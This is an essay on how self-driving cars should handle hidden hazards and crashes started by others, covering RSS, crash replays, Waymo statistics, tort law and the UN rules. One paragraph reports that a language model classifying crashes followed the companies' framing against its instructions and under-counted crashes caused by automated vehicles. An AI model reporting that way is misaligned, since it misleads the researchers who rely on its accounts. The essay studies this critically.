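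With the simulation's braking limit of 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the formula above allows about 41 km/h when the view is 15 metres. So near the crest, the car has to drive about a quarter below its target speed. That seems a small reduction on a hill, where the view soon opens up again. The test involved a single lane, though, and assumed that the car correctly detects everything in its line of sight. Nyberg and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption by treating a narrow strip of the visible area as hidden too.

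Planning for hidden road users slows a car more on city streets. *OnCue* (2026), a method for generating test scenarios with hidden road users, includes a version of a simple car-following planner that places virtual hazards near parked vehicles and in crossing lanes. *OnCue* compares this version with the ordinary planner, slowed until both covered the same median distance in four seconds when nobody stepped out. This required cutting the ordinary planner's desired speed to 30% of its original value, for example from 50 km/h to 15. The distance covered falls by less than the desired speed does, because a car that starts out faster than its new desired speed spends part of the four seconds slowing down, but passengers would certainly notice the loss.

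Such tests can also make a slow planner look safer than it is. If a simulated pedestrian crosses at a fixed time, a slow car may miss them only because it arrives after they have gone. *OnCue* therefore marks a run as late if the pedestrian follows a fixed timetable, the car doesn't touch them, and the car is more than 0.2 seconds behind a reference car when the pedestrian comes into view. It can also make a standing pedestrian start moving based on the car's progress, so that a cautious car still encounters them.

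### What RSS lets a car ignore

When a driver says "but I couldn't see him", the usual reply is that the driver should have been more careful. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want to define how careful a driver should be. They show that assuming the worst about every hidden place would be too cautious, using the example of a car waiting to join a main road beside a building. However far the car can see along the road, a vehicle just beyond that point could be travelling fast enough to make pulling out dangerous, so a car that assumed the worst would wait forever.

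Their solution is to let the car disregard certain situations as "unreasonable". The rules depend on the exposure time, the first moment at which nothing blocks the line between the car and the other road user. From then on, the usual proper response applies. Before then, the car must behave as if any hidden spot might contain someone moving at any speed, unless this would imply an unreasonable situation.

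One kind of unreasonable situation involves excessive speed. If the car at the junction can see 60 metres along the main road and may assume that nobody there exceeds 14 m/s, it has at least four seconds before a hidden vehicle can arrive. This speed limit can depend on the place and on who has priority. The car must also observe the limit itself, so that its speed does not put a driver who cannot see it in an unreasonable situation.

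The limit applies to sideways movement too. A car passing a parked bus may assume that no vehicle hidden in front of the bus is pulling out quickly, so it need not slow down much. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat a child behind a parked car the same way, and let the approaching car assume that a hidden pedestrian will not cut in front of it.

This differs considerably from the phantom rule. Suppose a child appears 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. With a response time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², the car hits the child at about 30 km/h. A planner that had placed a phantom there would have approached at 42 km/h and stopped in time. Under RSS, the faster car is not responsible for the collision if it braked properly once the child was visible.

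This treatment is hard to reconcile with the paper's own view of residential streets, where pedestrians have priority and drivers must be cautious around them. Learner drivers hear early on about children running out between parked cars, so calling the event unreasonable seems to misdescribe what people expect from careful drivers. But RSS does not have to treat it as unreasonable, because the maximum speeds assumed for hidden road users can vary with location. A regulator could set the maximum sideways speed at 3 m/s near schools and close to zero beside a fast road with a pavement. Near the school, RSS would then require roughly the same caution as planning for phantoms does.

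### Three cars and nobody responsible

The other kind of unreasonable situation arises from someone else's improper driving. In the earlier example, a car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, and the car behind hits that vehicle. The car behind must also swerve if it can do so safely, but a car beside it may make that unsafe.

With the values used earlier, a vehicle at 20 m/s that can brake at 4 m/s² needs a gap of 43 metres behind a moving car but 68 metres to stop for a stationary obstacle. If the car in front is 5 metres long and swerves when it is 5 metres from the obstacle, a follower keeping the 43-metre gap has 53 metres to stop. Even if it holds a steady speed during its half-second response and then brakes at 4 m/s², it hits the obstacle at about 27 km/h.

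The follower could avoid this by always keeping its full stopping distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that this distance is 45 metres at 30 m/s, even with very strong brakes and no response time, and note that motorway drivers commonly keep much less. They instead let the follower assume that the road beyond the car in front is clear if that car is still moving fast. If there were a stationary vehicle close ahead of it, a driver who was responding properly would already be braking.

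The inference fails if the driver in front is not paying attention. That driver breaks the rules but is not in the collision, so neither party to it is responsible. The theorem that at least one party to a collision must have broken the rules does not apply, because the follower and the stationary vehicle could not see each other.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if all road users comply with their rules, there are no collisions, even when some road users are hidden from others. The proof starts with road users close enough that they can always see each other, then extends to longer distances. When a third road user blocks the view between two others, it is closer to both and must already be responding properly to each, so its behaviour gives them enough information to act as if they could see each other. This guarantee fails if even one driver is inattentive. Suppose an inattentive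 driver is between a stationary car and a following car that cannot see it. If the following car then hits the stationary car and hurts someone inside, it has done harm by action, since it would have avoided the collision from further back.

Legal safety might require the longer gap. One of Vanholme's rules is that a driver must be able to avoid any foreseeable obstacle outside the visible area, and a broken-down car in a motorway lane is foreseeable. Under a strict reading of the rule, the follower would have to keep a gap of 68 metres, and other drivers would keep filling it.

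### A child from behind a parked vehicle

When a car hits a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle, people tend to say either that the car was going too fast for how much of the road was visible or that nobody could have prevented the crash. Both can be true of the same crash, because the first refers to the car's speed before the child appeared and the second to what could be done afterward.

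If a child appears 6 metres ahead of a car travelling at 42 km/h, braking cannot prevent the collision, and there may be no room to swerve. If the car had slowed to 28 km/h a few seconds earlier, it would have stopped in time. That slower approach was a physically possible trajectory, so the car did harm by action.

An engineer could have ruled the crash out only for children who move no faster than some assumed speed. If the hiding place is 2 metres from the car's path, 30 km/h is slow enough for a child who walks out, but the limit for a child who runs is 11 km/h. At 1 metre, the car would have to almost stop to be safe for a running child. No city would accept traffic that slow past every parked car. So even the guarantee against harm by action, the half of the 2008 claim that was supposed to be achievable, holds on an ordinary street only if people accept either very slow cars or an assumed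 speed that some children will exceed.

A collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 shows how narrow the margins are. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), an empty Waymo car was driving at 17 mph (27 km/h) past a queue of five vehicles near an elementary school at about 8:30 am. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle in the queue and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV in front. The Waymo braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) reported that the fire department examined her and let her go. Her injuries were minor.

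Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. In the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. That impact would have carried more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if the model is right, the car's quick reaction may have spared her a serious injury.

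The comparison appears to start the human driver at the same 17 mph, so it measures how well the car reacted, not whether it should have been going more slowly. The reported speeds allow a rough check of whether a lower speed would have prevented the collision. Constant braking over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount, and slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces it by 289 − 36 = 253. At 15 mph the square of the speed is only 225, so with the same reaction and the same braking from the same spot, the car would have stopped before it reached her.

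The girl had also nearly cleared the car's path. She came from the car's left and was struck near its right headlight, so she might have passed in front of it if it had arrived slightly later.

The crash site was about 12 metres past the end of a school zone with a 15 mph limit. The limit at the site was 25 mph, and the Waymo was travelling well below it. A planner that relied on the posted limit would have treated the end of the zone as the end of the danger, although the queue of cars, from which children were likely to get out, continued beyond it. Parked vehicles line most city streets, and slowing to 15 mph for all of them would add a lot of travel time. But a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time is a much stronger reason to expect a child, and this one was in plain view.

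Five days after the crash, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. NHTSA also noted a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in its opening document. It asked Waymo how its cars recognise school zones and how they detect children and groups of children. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply, so readers cannot learn from it what running speed the planner assumes for a child its sensors cannot see.

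## The duty to avoid crashes that others start

Under the basic rules of RSS, a car may stay in its lane while a distracted driver drifts into it, even if braking would prevent the crash. The other driver is then responsible, but people in both cars may be hurt. The fifth RSS rule covers this case by requiring a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. This rule is the part of RSS closest to the second clause of Asimov's law, though how much the car must do depends on technical definitions.

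### What the fifth rule requires

The planner first has to predict what the other driver will do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a "naive prediction", in which the other vehicle keeps its current acceleration, *a*₀. If it is slowing down from speed *v*₀, it reaches zero speed after −*v*₀/*a*₀ seconds and stays there. The planner predicts lengthways and sideways motion separately, so a car drifting sideways at a steady half a metre per second keeps drifting at that speed.

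An evasive manoeuvre is a planned movement that avoids a collision with the other vehicle if the naive prediction is right, and that ends with the two no longer dangerously close. It is legal if it also meets two conditions:

- At the start, the car's acceleration satisfies the basic proper response towards everyone else.
- The car never accelerates, brakes or moves sideways harder than the model allows.

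The duty begins when the situation is already dangerous, the other driver has failed to respond properly, and a legal evasive manoeuvre exists.

Two cars, each 4.5 metres long, are driving level with each other at 20 m/s. The one on the right drifts left at half a metre per second. With the values used earlier, the situation becomes dangerous when the gap between them shrinks to about 1.2 metres. The drifting driver then has half a second to respond. If she does nothing in that time, the gap shrinks to just under a metre, and the cars will touch about two seconds later.

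The car on the left can brake at 4 m/s². After 1.5 seconds it has fallen back by its own length, so the other car drifts across in front of it. After about two seconds it is slow enough and far enough behind for the distance to count as safe. Braking is therefore a legal evasive manoeuvre, and the car must either brake or find another legal way to avoid the crash. It could move left if the lane on that side is empty. If a third car is close beside it in that lane, moving left would break the basic rules, so it has to brake.

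The rule interprets "without causing another" narrowly, to mean without breaking an RSS rule towards someone else. Whether the car would break a rule is easier to compute than whether someone else would get hurt. A van following 10 metres behind the braking car might run into it, but RSS allows a front car to brake at up to 8 m/s², and a van that close has already broken the rule on following distance. RSS therefore permits the manoeuvre, even though it may replace a sideswipe with a rear-end crash.

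Because the rule makes an evasive manoeuvre part of the proper response, a car that could have made one and did not shares responsibility for the crash with the driver who drifted. Its manufacturer cannot defend it just by pointing out that the other driver left her lane.

### Why this is not a guarantee

The boxed-in car described earlier could not get clear of its drifting neighbour even by braking fully, so it had no evasive manoeuvre available and this rule placed no further duty on it.

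Even when an evasive manoeuvre exists, it can fail, because the naive prediction, unlike a conservative model, covers only one future. In the example above, the drifting driver might notice the danger and also brake at 4 m/s² while still moving left. The cars would then stay level and collide. The planner can revise its manoeuvre when it detects her braking, but that may be too late to avoid the collision.

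The proof that RSS prevents collisions doesn't cover the fifth rule, because the proof assumes that everyone complies and the rule applies only when somebody does not. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show only that the proof still holds when the rule is added, since a legal manoeuvre never contradicts the basic rules. The car therefore has a duty to try to avoid the crash when its planner can find a way, but there is no theorem about how often the planner will find one.

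### Speeding up for the car behind

The basic rules do not require a car to speed up for a fast car behind it, because the front car might have to brake for a vehicle ahead at the same time.

The two demands can conflict because one sets a lower limit on the car's acceleration and the other an upper limit. Avoiding the car behind might require an acceleration of at least 1 m/s² while avoiding the braking car ahead requires at most −4 m/s², and no acceleration meets both. RSS already contains one lower limit, the cap of 8 m/s² on a front car's braking, but this causes no conflict because the rules never require a car to brake that hard.

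Giving priority to avoiding the car ahead would not repair the stronger duty. The driver behind could not count on the front car speeding up, because a third car might be in its way. He would have to keep the same distance as before, so the duty would add nothing to the proof. A proof about two cars at a time can use only duties that each car can fulfil whatever the others do.

The fifth rule carries no such guarantee, so it can require what the basic rules leave out. If the road ahead is clear and the driver behind has failed to brake, speeding up may be a legal evasive manoeuvre. The car at the red light with an empty lane beside it may also have a legal evasive manoeuvre. A truck approaching at 14 m/s becomes dangerously close at about 37 metres. Its driver has half a second to respond, during which the truck covers 7 metres. If the driver has not braked by then, the truck will reach the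 car in about 2.2 seconds.

At a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s², the limit used earlier, the car needs two seconds to move 2 metres, roughly its own width. It therefore has about a fifth of a second to decide, even assuming it can steer that sharply from a standstill. RSS does require the waiting car to act, but so late that it may be unable to. An engineer who wanted the car to escape would have it start moving before the truck driver broke any rule.

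### The pedestrian who crosses against the light

In the earlier example, the woman with the phone waits at a red pedestrian signal while a car approaches at 30 km/h. Suppose she steps out when the car is 12 metres away, which is less than its safe distance of about 17 metres. Under the rule described there, the car is not responsible if it hits her.

On its own, that would excuse a crash the car could have avoided. The basic proper response lets the car accelerate for half a second and then brake at 4 m/s², which means it hits her at about 22 km/h. If it holds its speed for that half-second and then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops more than 3 metres short of her. Braking that hard is within the model's limits, so it is a legal evasive manoeuvre, and the fifth rule requires it. She broke the rules by stepping out, but the car would share responsibility if it hit her.

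The rule protects her less if she steps out 5 metres ahead. Full braking no longer prevents the collision, and there may be no room to swerve. An evasive manoeuvre must by definition avoid the collision altogether, so braking that only reduces the impact does not qualify. The rule then requires only the basic response, and the car hits her at about 35 km/h. Full braking after the same half-second would reduce this to 27 km/h. Any sensible engineer would make the car brake hard anyway, but a formal definition of care should require it.

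### Breaking a traffic rule to avoid a crash

Sometimes a car can avoid hitting a person only by illegally crossing a lane line. Vanholme's legally safe car would stay in its lane and make an emergency stop, even if it still hit the person. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that this misreads the law. American courts recognise a necessity defence, which allows a driver to break a rule to prevent an imminent and greater harm if there is no reasonable lawful alternative.

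They derive a ranking of the vehicle's duties from this. The vehicle must first keep its duty of care to every road user, and may not breach its duty to one person to rescue another. Within that limit, it must avoid harm, even if it has to break a traffic rule. Otherwise it must obey the traffic code, including speed limits that human drivers routinely ignore. They would apply this ranking even if the vehicle had created the danger itself, although the necessity defence might then fail in court.

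When the planner predicts a collision, it looks for a trajectory in this order:

1. One that avoids the collision, obeys the traffic code and keeps a proper distance from everyone.
2. One that avoids it and obeys the code, but comes too close to the person already in danger.
3. One that avoids it by breaking the code, endangers nobody new, and ends in lawful driving or a safe stop.
4. If none of these exists, one that brakes and steers as hard as possible to soften the impact, still without endangering anyone new.

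The fourth step closes the gap in the RSS definition. The third step applies to the main example, in which a pedestrian steps in front of a car on a road with a double yellow line. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car crosses the line and then returns to its lane. If another car is coming, the first car stays in its lane, brakes and hits the pedestrian.

Much then depends on how close the oncoming car must be before crossing the line endangers its driver. D'Amato and colleagues consider the RSS following distance much longer than the legal duty of care requires, and warn that too large a margin can rule out an escape that would have worked. With the values used earlier, RSS requires about 75 metres between two cars approaching each other, each travelling at 14 m/s. If a swerve takes two seconds, they close 56 metres in that time. RSS would therefore rule out the swerve if the oncoming car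 were 70 metres away, although the swerve would end with 14 metres, or half a second, to spare. The oncoming driver might well feel endangered, and the principles do not specify how large the margin must be.

They also cover a vehicle that loses track of its surroundings. If it had predicted a collision with a person when its perception failed, it must assume that the person is still there, even if it can no longer locate them. The year after the article appeared, Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco lost accurate track of the woman just before hitting her, and then dragged her while pulling over.

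### Counting risk instead

The approach of D'Amato and colleagues protects anyone who is not yet in danger. The planner in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023) starts from the risk each trajectory poses to each person. It is designed to distribute that risk fairly by keeping the total low, giving priority to whoever is worst off, treating people equally, accounting for who is responsible for the danger, and setting a maximum acceptable risk. Staying in the lane is one candidate trajectory among many, and the planner does not favor it for being an omission.

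The two approaches lead to different choices about the pedestrian and the oncoming car. Suppose, using invented figures, that staying in the lane gives the pedestrian a 30% chance of dying and swerving gives the oncoming driver a 1% chance. A planner that minimised total risk would swerve, while one that followed the principles of D'Amato and colleagues would stay in the lane. It would stay even if the oncoming driver's chance of dying were 0.1%, because D'Amato and colleagues count every collision as harm regardless of severity.

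Their practical objection is that nobody can reliably predict how a collision several seconds away will turn out. They also cite the philosopher Patrick Lin's warning that a car which minimises harm might aim for a cyclist with a helmet instead of one without, because the cyclist with the helmet is more likely to survive. The practical objection is weaker in an emergency that will be over in two seconds, and a rough prediction is enough to judge that hitting a pedestrian at speed is worse than a glancing blow between two cars.

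The objection from rights is harder to answer. The oncoming driver has done nothing to become involved, and is entitled not to be put at risk to solve someone else's emergency. But drivers already expose strangers to small risks for much less than saving a life, as when they overtake a tractor to save a minute. A ban on adding any risk therefore looks too strict as an ethical principle. It is easier to defend as a rule for machines, since an inspector can test whether a car ever swerves towards someone new, but would struggle to check the risk estimates behind thousands of split-second choices.

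### Accepting a small risk to protect someone else

The car can sometimes protect a person by staying where it is. *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* (Goodall, 2014) describes an automated car waiting in traffic with a pedestrian on the crossing ahead. A distracted driver approaches from behind at 30 mph (48 km/h). The car can pull into the next lane, but the driver may then hit the pedestrian. Even if he brakes, he needs about 12 metres to stop. If the car stays, it absorbs much of the impact, and its passenger may suffer only whiplash.

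As written, the fifth RSS rule would require the car to pull into the empty lane if it had time. This avoids the crash and breaks no rule towards the pedestrian, since the car does not move towards her. The principles of D'Amato and colleagues would also permit this, because she never comes too close to the car. Under both, the distracted driver is responsible for her. By the definitions adopted earlier, the car would allow harm to her rather than do it.

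American common law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger. Goodall lists exceptions for people who caused the danger, agreed by contract to help or have a special relationship with the victim, and none of these obviously fits the waiting car. A utilitarian car, which minimises total harm, would stay. But it would also stay if the impact left its passenger paralysed, as long as paralysis was a lesser harm than the pedestrian's death, and Goodall expects most people to find this unacceptable. A duty to help only when the harm to the passenger is small avoids that result, but nobody has worked out how small it must be.

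The answer is much clearer for an empty car, which is a common case. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that 52% of the driverless vehicles in the federal crash reports it analysed had no passenger. With nobody aboard, the car would risk mainly its own bodywork by staying, although the driver behind could also be hurt. It is hard to see why an operator should be free to protect a bumper if a pedestrian's legs would be injured as a result.

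Goodall also asks whether a car in the next lane should drive into the gap to block the distracted driver. A planner based only on total risk might do it. D'Amato and colleagues would forbid it, because their vehicle never deliberately creates one collision to resolve another. There is good reason to hesitate even if the blocking car is empty, because the distracted driver might have been about to look up and brake, in which case the blocking car would have caused the only crash.

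Buyers will probably prefer cars that protect the people inside them. Goodall warns that a manufacturer could build in this preference without advertising it, and that complex software would make the preference hard to prove. He suggests regulation and testing to prevent this.

### Replaying fatal crashes

A duty to avoid crashes that others start is of little use if vehicles cannot carry it out. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman proposes judging vehicles by whether they avoid the crashes they reasonably could, whoever is to blame. If another driver runs a red light and the autonomous vehicle has time to stop but does not, Koopman counts the failure to stop as an unforced error.

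Waymo's study *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) came closest to measuring this. It examined fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. According to Axios' *Waymo study* (2021), the researchers reconstructed 72 crashes and replaced a human driver with Waymo's software in simulation, separately for the initiator, whose behaviour started the conflict, and the responder, who had to react.

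Waymo's *replaying real life* (2021) reports 91 simulations. In 52 of them the software replaced the initiator, and it avoided every crash, mostly by doing ordinary things like keeping to the speed limit and stopping at red lights. In the other 39 it replaced the responder. 9to5Google reported that it avoided 82% of these crashes without hard braking or an urgent swerve, and made another 10% less severe. In all of the crashes it made less severe, another vehicle turned across its path at an intersection. It didn't avoid or lessen the crash in the remaining 8%, or three simulations. According to Claims Journal (2021), someone hit the simulated car from behind in all three, much as the truck does at the red light.

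The two results fit the 2008 claim fairly well. A car could prevent all the crashes it would otherwise have started, but only most of those that others started. But the study was Waymo's own and used software that is now more than five years old. It also could not reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause, because every case was based on a crash involving human drivers.

### Comparison with an attentive driver

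The same selection makes the comparison with people unfair. Every human driver in the sample had failed to avoid a fatal crash, so their avoidance rate was zero by design. Some were drunk or looking away. Waymo therefore built NIEON, a model of a driver who is unimpaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. In 2022 it reported that this model avoided 62.5% of the crashes in a set of responder simulations, against 75% for its own software. An attentive human would thus have prevented most of them too, and the software's advantage was much smaller than the first study might suggest.

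The result of such a comparison depends heavily on how quickly the model reacts. In the earlier example, a car at 14 m/s stopped in 35 metres with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. With a reaction time of 2 seconds, it would still be moving at about 36 km/h after the same distance. A half-second difference in the model's reaction time can therefore determine whether the software looks better than a human or only as good. The model's reaction times need checking against those of real drivers facing similar hazards, especially if a company compares its software with a model it designed itself.

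Waymo uses the model to test collision avoidance but not to calculate crash rates on the road. For that, it would need to know how many miles people drive while sober and watching the right part of the road, and nobody records this.

### Results on the road

Waymo's figures for 271 million driverless miles to June 2026 show 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had in the same areas, in addition to the 82% reduction in injury crashes mentioned earlier. The figures include every crash in which something touched the Waymo car, whoever was at fault. Waymo publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat the calculation.

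The size of the reduction varies by type of injury crash:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into another's rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |

In a typical two-vehicle crash, one driver starts the conflict and the other responds, so average drivers are in about as many crashes that others started as crashes they started themselves. A car that never started a crash, but responded no better than average, would be in roughly half as many of these crashes as an average driver.

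Waymo's cars had 15 crashes at intersections, compared with an expected 404. Other drivers would have started about 202 of the expected crashes. Even if other drivers started all 15 that happened, Waymo's cars avoided more than nine in ten of the crashes that others would have started. This assumes that the cars met as many dangerous drivers per mile as anyone else, which may not be true if they drove on easier routes or at easier times. But the difference is so large that the cars' good responses probably explain much of it.

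Rear-end crashes, by contrast, fall by almost exactly half. This is what one would expect if the autonomous car hardly ever runs into the vehicle ahead, but other drivers hit it from behind as often as they do any other car.

Jang measured this pattern directly by comparing driverless vehicles from every operator that reports crashes to NHTSA with a national sample of police-reported human crashes from 2021 to 2024. The study measures a vehicle's role in a crash, not fault or crash frequency. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles hit the vehicle in front 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind (95% confidence interval: 5 to 23). For human drivers the ratio is one to one, because each such crash has one vehicle in front and one behind.

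Driverless cars might provoke these crashes by braking abruptly, which would increase the number of times others hit them and make the ratio look better than it should. Jang looked for signs of this by comparing how often driverless and human-driven cars were stationary at impact. Driverless cars were stationary slightly less often, which is mildly reassuring but does not rule out hard braking just before impact.

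In other types of crash, driverless vehicles were stationary at impact much more often than human-driven ones. In same-direction sideswipes, 65% of driverless vehicles had stopped, compared with 6% of human-driven vehicles in the same position. When one vehicle turned into another's path, the figures were 42% and 5%. Passive safety would produce statistics like these. Stopping protects others from the car's own motion, but the car may also have waited in a place it could have left.

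Jang also found a reason to be careful with operators' accounts of who hit whom. A language model sorted the crashes by role, using the companies' written descriptions. In 26 cases, the recorded damage indicated that the automated vehicle struck the other, but the model classified only seven that way. Its answers tended to follow the company's framing even when it was instructed to consider only where the vehicles touched. Jang therefore based the rear-end result on the recorded contact points.

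### Independent checks and insurance claims

The most important check on Waymo's own figures is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study that found the 68% reduction in police-reportable crashes mentioned earlier. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) adds that injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's 82% for a longer period. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Like Waymo's, these figures count crashes regardless of fault.

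Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the human average in such studies includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. That average is the right comparison for deciding whether the cars make the roads safer, but it is less useful for deciding whether a particular car did enough to avoid a crash, because nobody would accept an average that includes drunk drivers as a standard of care.

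Insurance claims come closer to measuring fault, because people usually claim against the driver they hold responsible. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo published a first study in 2024, which covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers, and no injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a larger study by the same group, covering 25.3 million miles in four cities, found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to the newest human-driven cars, many of which can brake automatically.

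These studies are old now that Waymo has driven 271 million miles, but the second comparison still shows that better brakes and warning systems explain little of the difference. However, claims data leave out the crashes that matter most for the fifth rule. If a Waymo could have moved out of a speeding driver's way and did not, the injured people would normally claim against the speeding driver, so the crash would not appear in Waymo's claims record.

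Waymo's crash comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a freeway crash in which an SUV tried to drive round a Waymo and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below, and two of its passengers complained of back pain. If the SUV never touched the Waymo, their injuries would not count in the comparison, even if the Waymo could have prevented them by driving differently.

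## How law and public judgement treat acts and omissions

The people hurt when the pickup truck fell from the freeway would normally claim against the driver of the SUV that hit the truck. They might also have a claim against Waymo, depending on what its car had done. If the car had stopped in a fast lane for no reason, a court could find that it helped to create the danger. If it was driving normally but could have made room for the SUV, the claim would probably fail, because common-law courts seldom hold anyone liable for not preventing harm that someone else caused.

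### Why a driver owes more than a bystander

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered liability for failing to act in *Stovin v Wise* (1996). A bank of earth blocked the view at a junction, and a driver who pulled out hit a motorcyclist. The county council knew the junction was dangerous and had agreed to pay for removing the bank, but never followed up. The driver was liable, but the judges held by three votes to two that the council was not. One of Lord Hoffmann's reasons, which he called the "Why pick on me?" argument, was that many people may be able to prevent a harm, and it is hard to explain why one of them should pay rather than another.

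Someone who created the danger cannot rely on that argument. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that courts often follow, the test is therefore whether a person's conduct as a whole created a risk. One of its examples is a driver who fails to brake. Failing to brake is an omission when considered alone, but driving created the risk, so the driver owes reasonable care. The same reasoning applies to the car that hits the woman with the phone at a steady 30 km/h.

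The duty also applies when someone else makes the mistake. A driver with a green light is negligent too if they see a car running the red and have time to stop but do not, and the court can divide the damages between the two drivers. The fifth RSS rule is similar but applies only if the car can avoid the crash altogether. In tort law, a driver who could not have avoided the crash but could have reduced the impact may be liable for the extra injury.

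The car waiting at the red light did not create the danger from the truck, so its operator probably has no duty to protect a stranger whom the car could have shielded. The operator may have a duty to protect a passenger, however. The *Restatement* lists some relationships that carry such a duty, including the one between a common carrier, such as a bus company, and its passengers. If a court treated a robotaxi company as a common carrier, the company would have to take reasonable care to protect its passenger from the truck.

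This has an awkward result in Goodall's example, where the waiting car could protect a pedestrian by staying put and absorbing the impact. The operator would have a legal reason to move the car to protect its passenger, but no legal reason to keep it there to protect the pedestrian. If the car were empty, the reason to move it would disappear, but the law would still not require it to stay.

People injured by a driverless car can also sue its manufacturer for selling a defective product. They usually try to show that a safer design was feasible, so the argument shifts from the last two seconds before the crash to choices made years earlier, such as leaving out rear sensors. Since *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), American courts have held carmakers liable when a poor design makes injuries worse, even if the design did not cause the collision. A lawyer could argue that software which detects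 a truck and does nothing is a comparable defect. That would extend the principle further than it may seem, because an evasive manoeuvre, unlike a stronger steering column, can put other people at risk.

These duties require a driver or manufacturer to take reasonable care, not to prevent every injury. A defendant can therefore be found liable without having broken any formal safety rule, and can avoid liability even if someone died.

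### Stopping and helping when nobody is driving

People involved in a crash have more legal duties than people who merely see it. Article 31 of the 1968 Vienna Convention requires a driver involved in an accident to stop as soon as possible without creating further danger. In Britain, a driver must stop and give their details but need not give first aid, while California requires reasonable assistance to the injured, which can include arranging transport to hospital. German criminal law punishes even bystanders who fail to help in an emergency when they reasonably could.

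Under a related rule in American tort law, someone who injures another person and leaves them helpless must take reasonable care to prevent further harm if they know or have reason to know about the injury. This duty applies even if the injury was nobody's fault. So even if no reasonable driver could have avoided hitting the woman in the Cruise crash of October 2023, Cruise would still have had a duty not to make her injuries worse. A camera showed her legs throughout, so it would have been hard to argue that Cruise had no reason to know, through its system, that she was there.

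When a car has no driver, somebody has to decide who carries out the driver's duties after an accident. The car can stop and stay where it is, and remote staff can call an ambulance, but neither can put pressure on a wound. A 2017 Texas law requires the automated vehicle "or any human operator" to meet the ordinary duties after an accident, but does not specify how a vehicle would do so. German law requires each driverless vehicle to have a human technical supervisor, who must contact the passengers and take steps to protect traffic once the vehicle has stopped in a minimal risk condition.

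The ITU (2021), the UN telecommunications agency, examined the subject through a scenario it calls the Molly problem, in which an unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits a young girl who is crossing the road alone, with no witnesses. The ITU based a survey on Article 31, asking people how the vehicle should behave afterwards and what data they would expect it to have recorded. A car that did not detect the impact would drive on, whereas a human driver who left Molly in the road would commit a crime.

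The new UN rules on automated driving address part of this. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, quotes a requirement in the draft that a vehicle remain stationary after a collision "unless directed by a road safety agent", such as a police officer. This requirement would have prohibited the manoeuvre in which Cruise's car dragged the woman. The Alliance objects that help may take a long time to arrive in much of the country. The objection is fair for a car left on a railway line or just beyond a blind bend, but it does not justify letting a car move before anyone has checked underneath it.

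An officer also needs a way to give the car instructions. In British guidance proposed in April 2026 and summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), these include stopping after a collision and moving out of the way, and a manufacturer may meet the requirement through remote staff or by letting the officer drive. According to GlobalAutoRegs, negotiators considered a British paper in October 2026 that listed a vehicle's obligations after it has stopped among the open questions. NHTSA is also considering a chapter on post-crash behaviour in its voluntary American guidance, and will accept comments until at least July 2027.

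### The UN rules of 2026

The negotiations produced two texts because two international agreements cover vehicle standards. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement, under which most member countries approve vehicles before manufacturers can sell them. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The committees for the two agreements voted for both texts in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives the date of adoption as 24 June.

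Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the member countries do so, the regulation takes effect when that period ends, in late January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported an earlier start, in about a month. Once in force, the regulation will apply in every member country that has neither objected nor chosen to delay. The members include Japan, the United Kingdom and the countries of the European Union, but not the United States, Canada or China.

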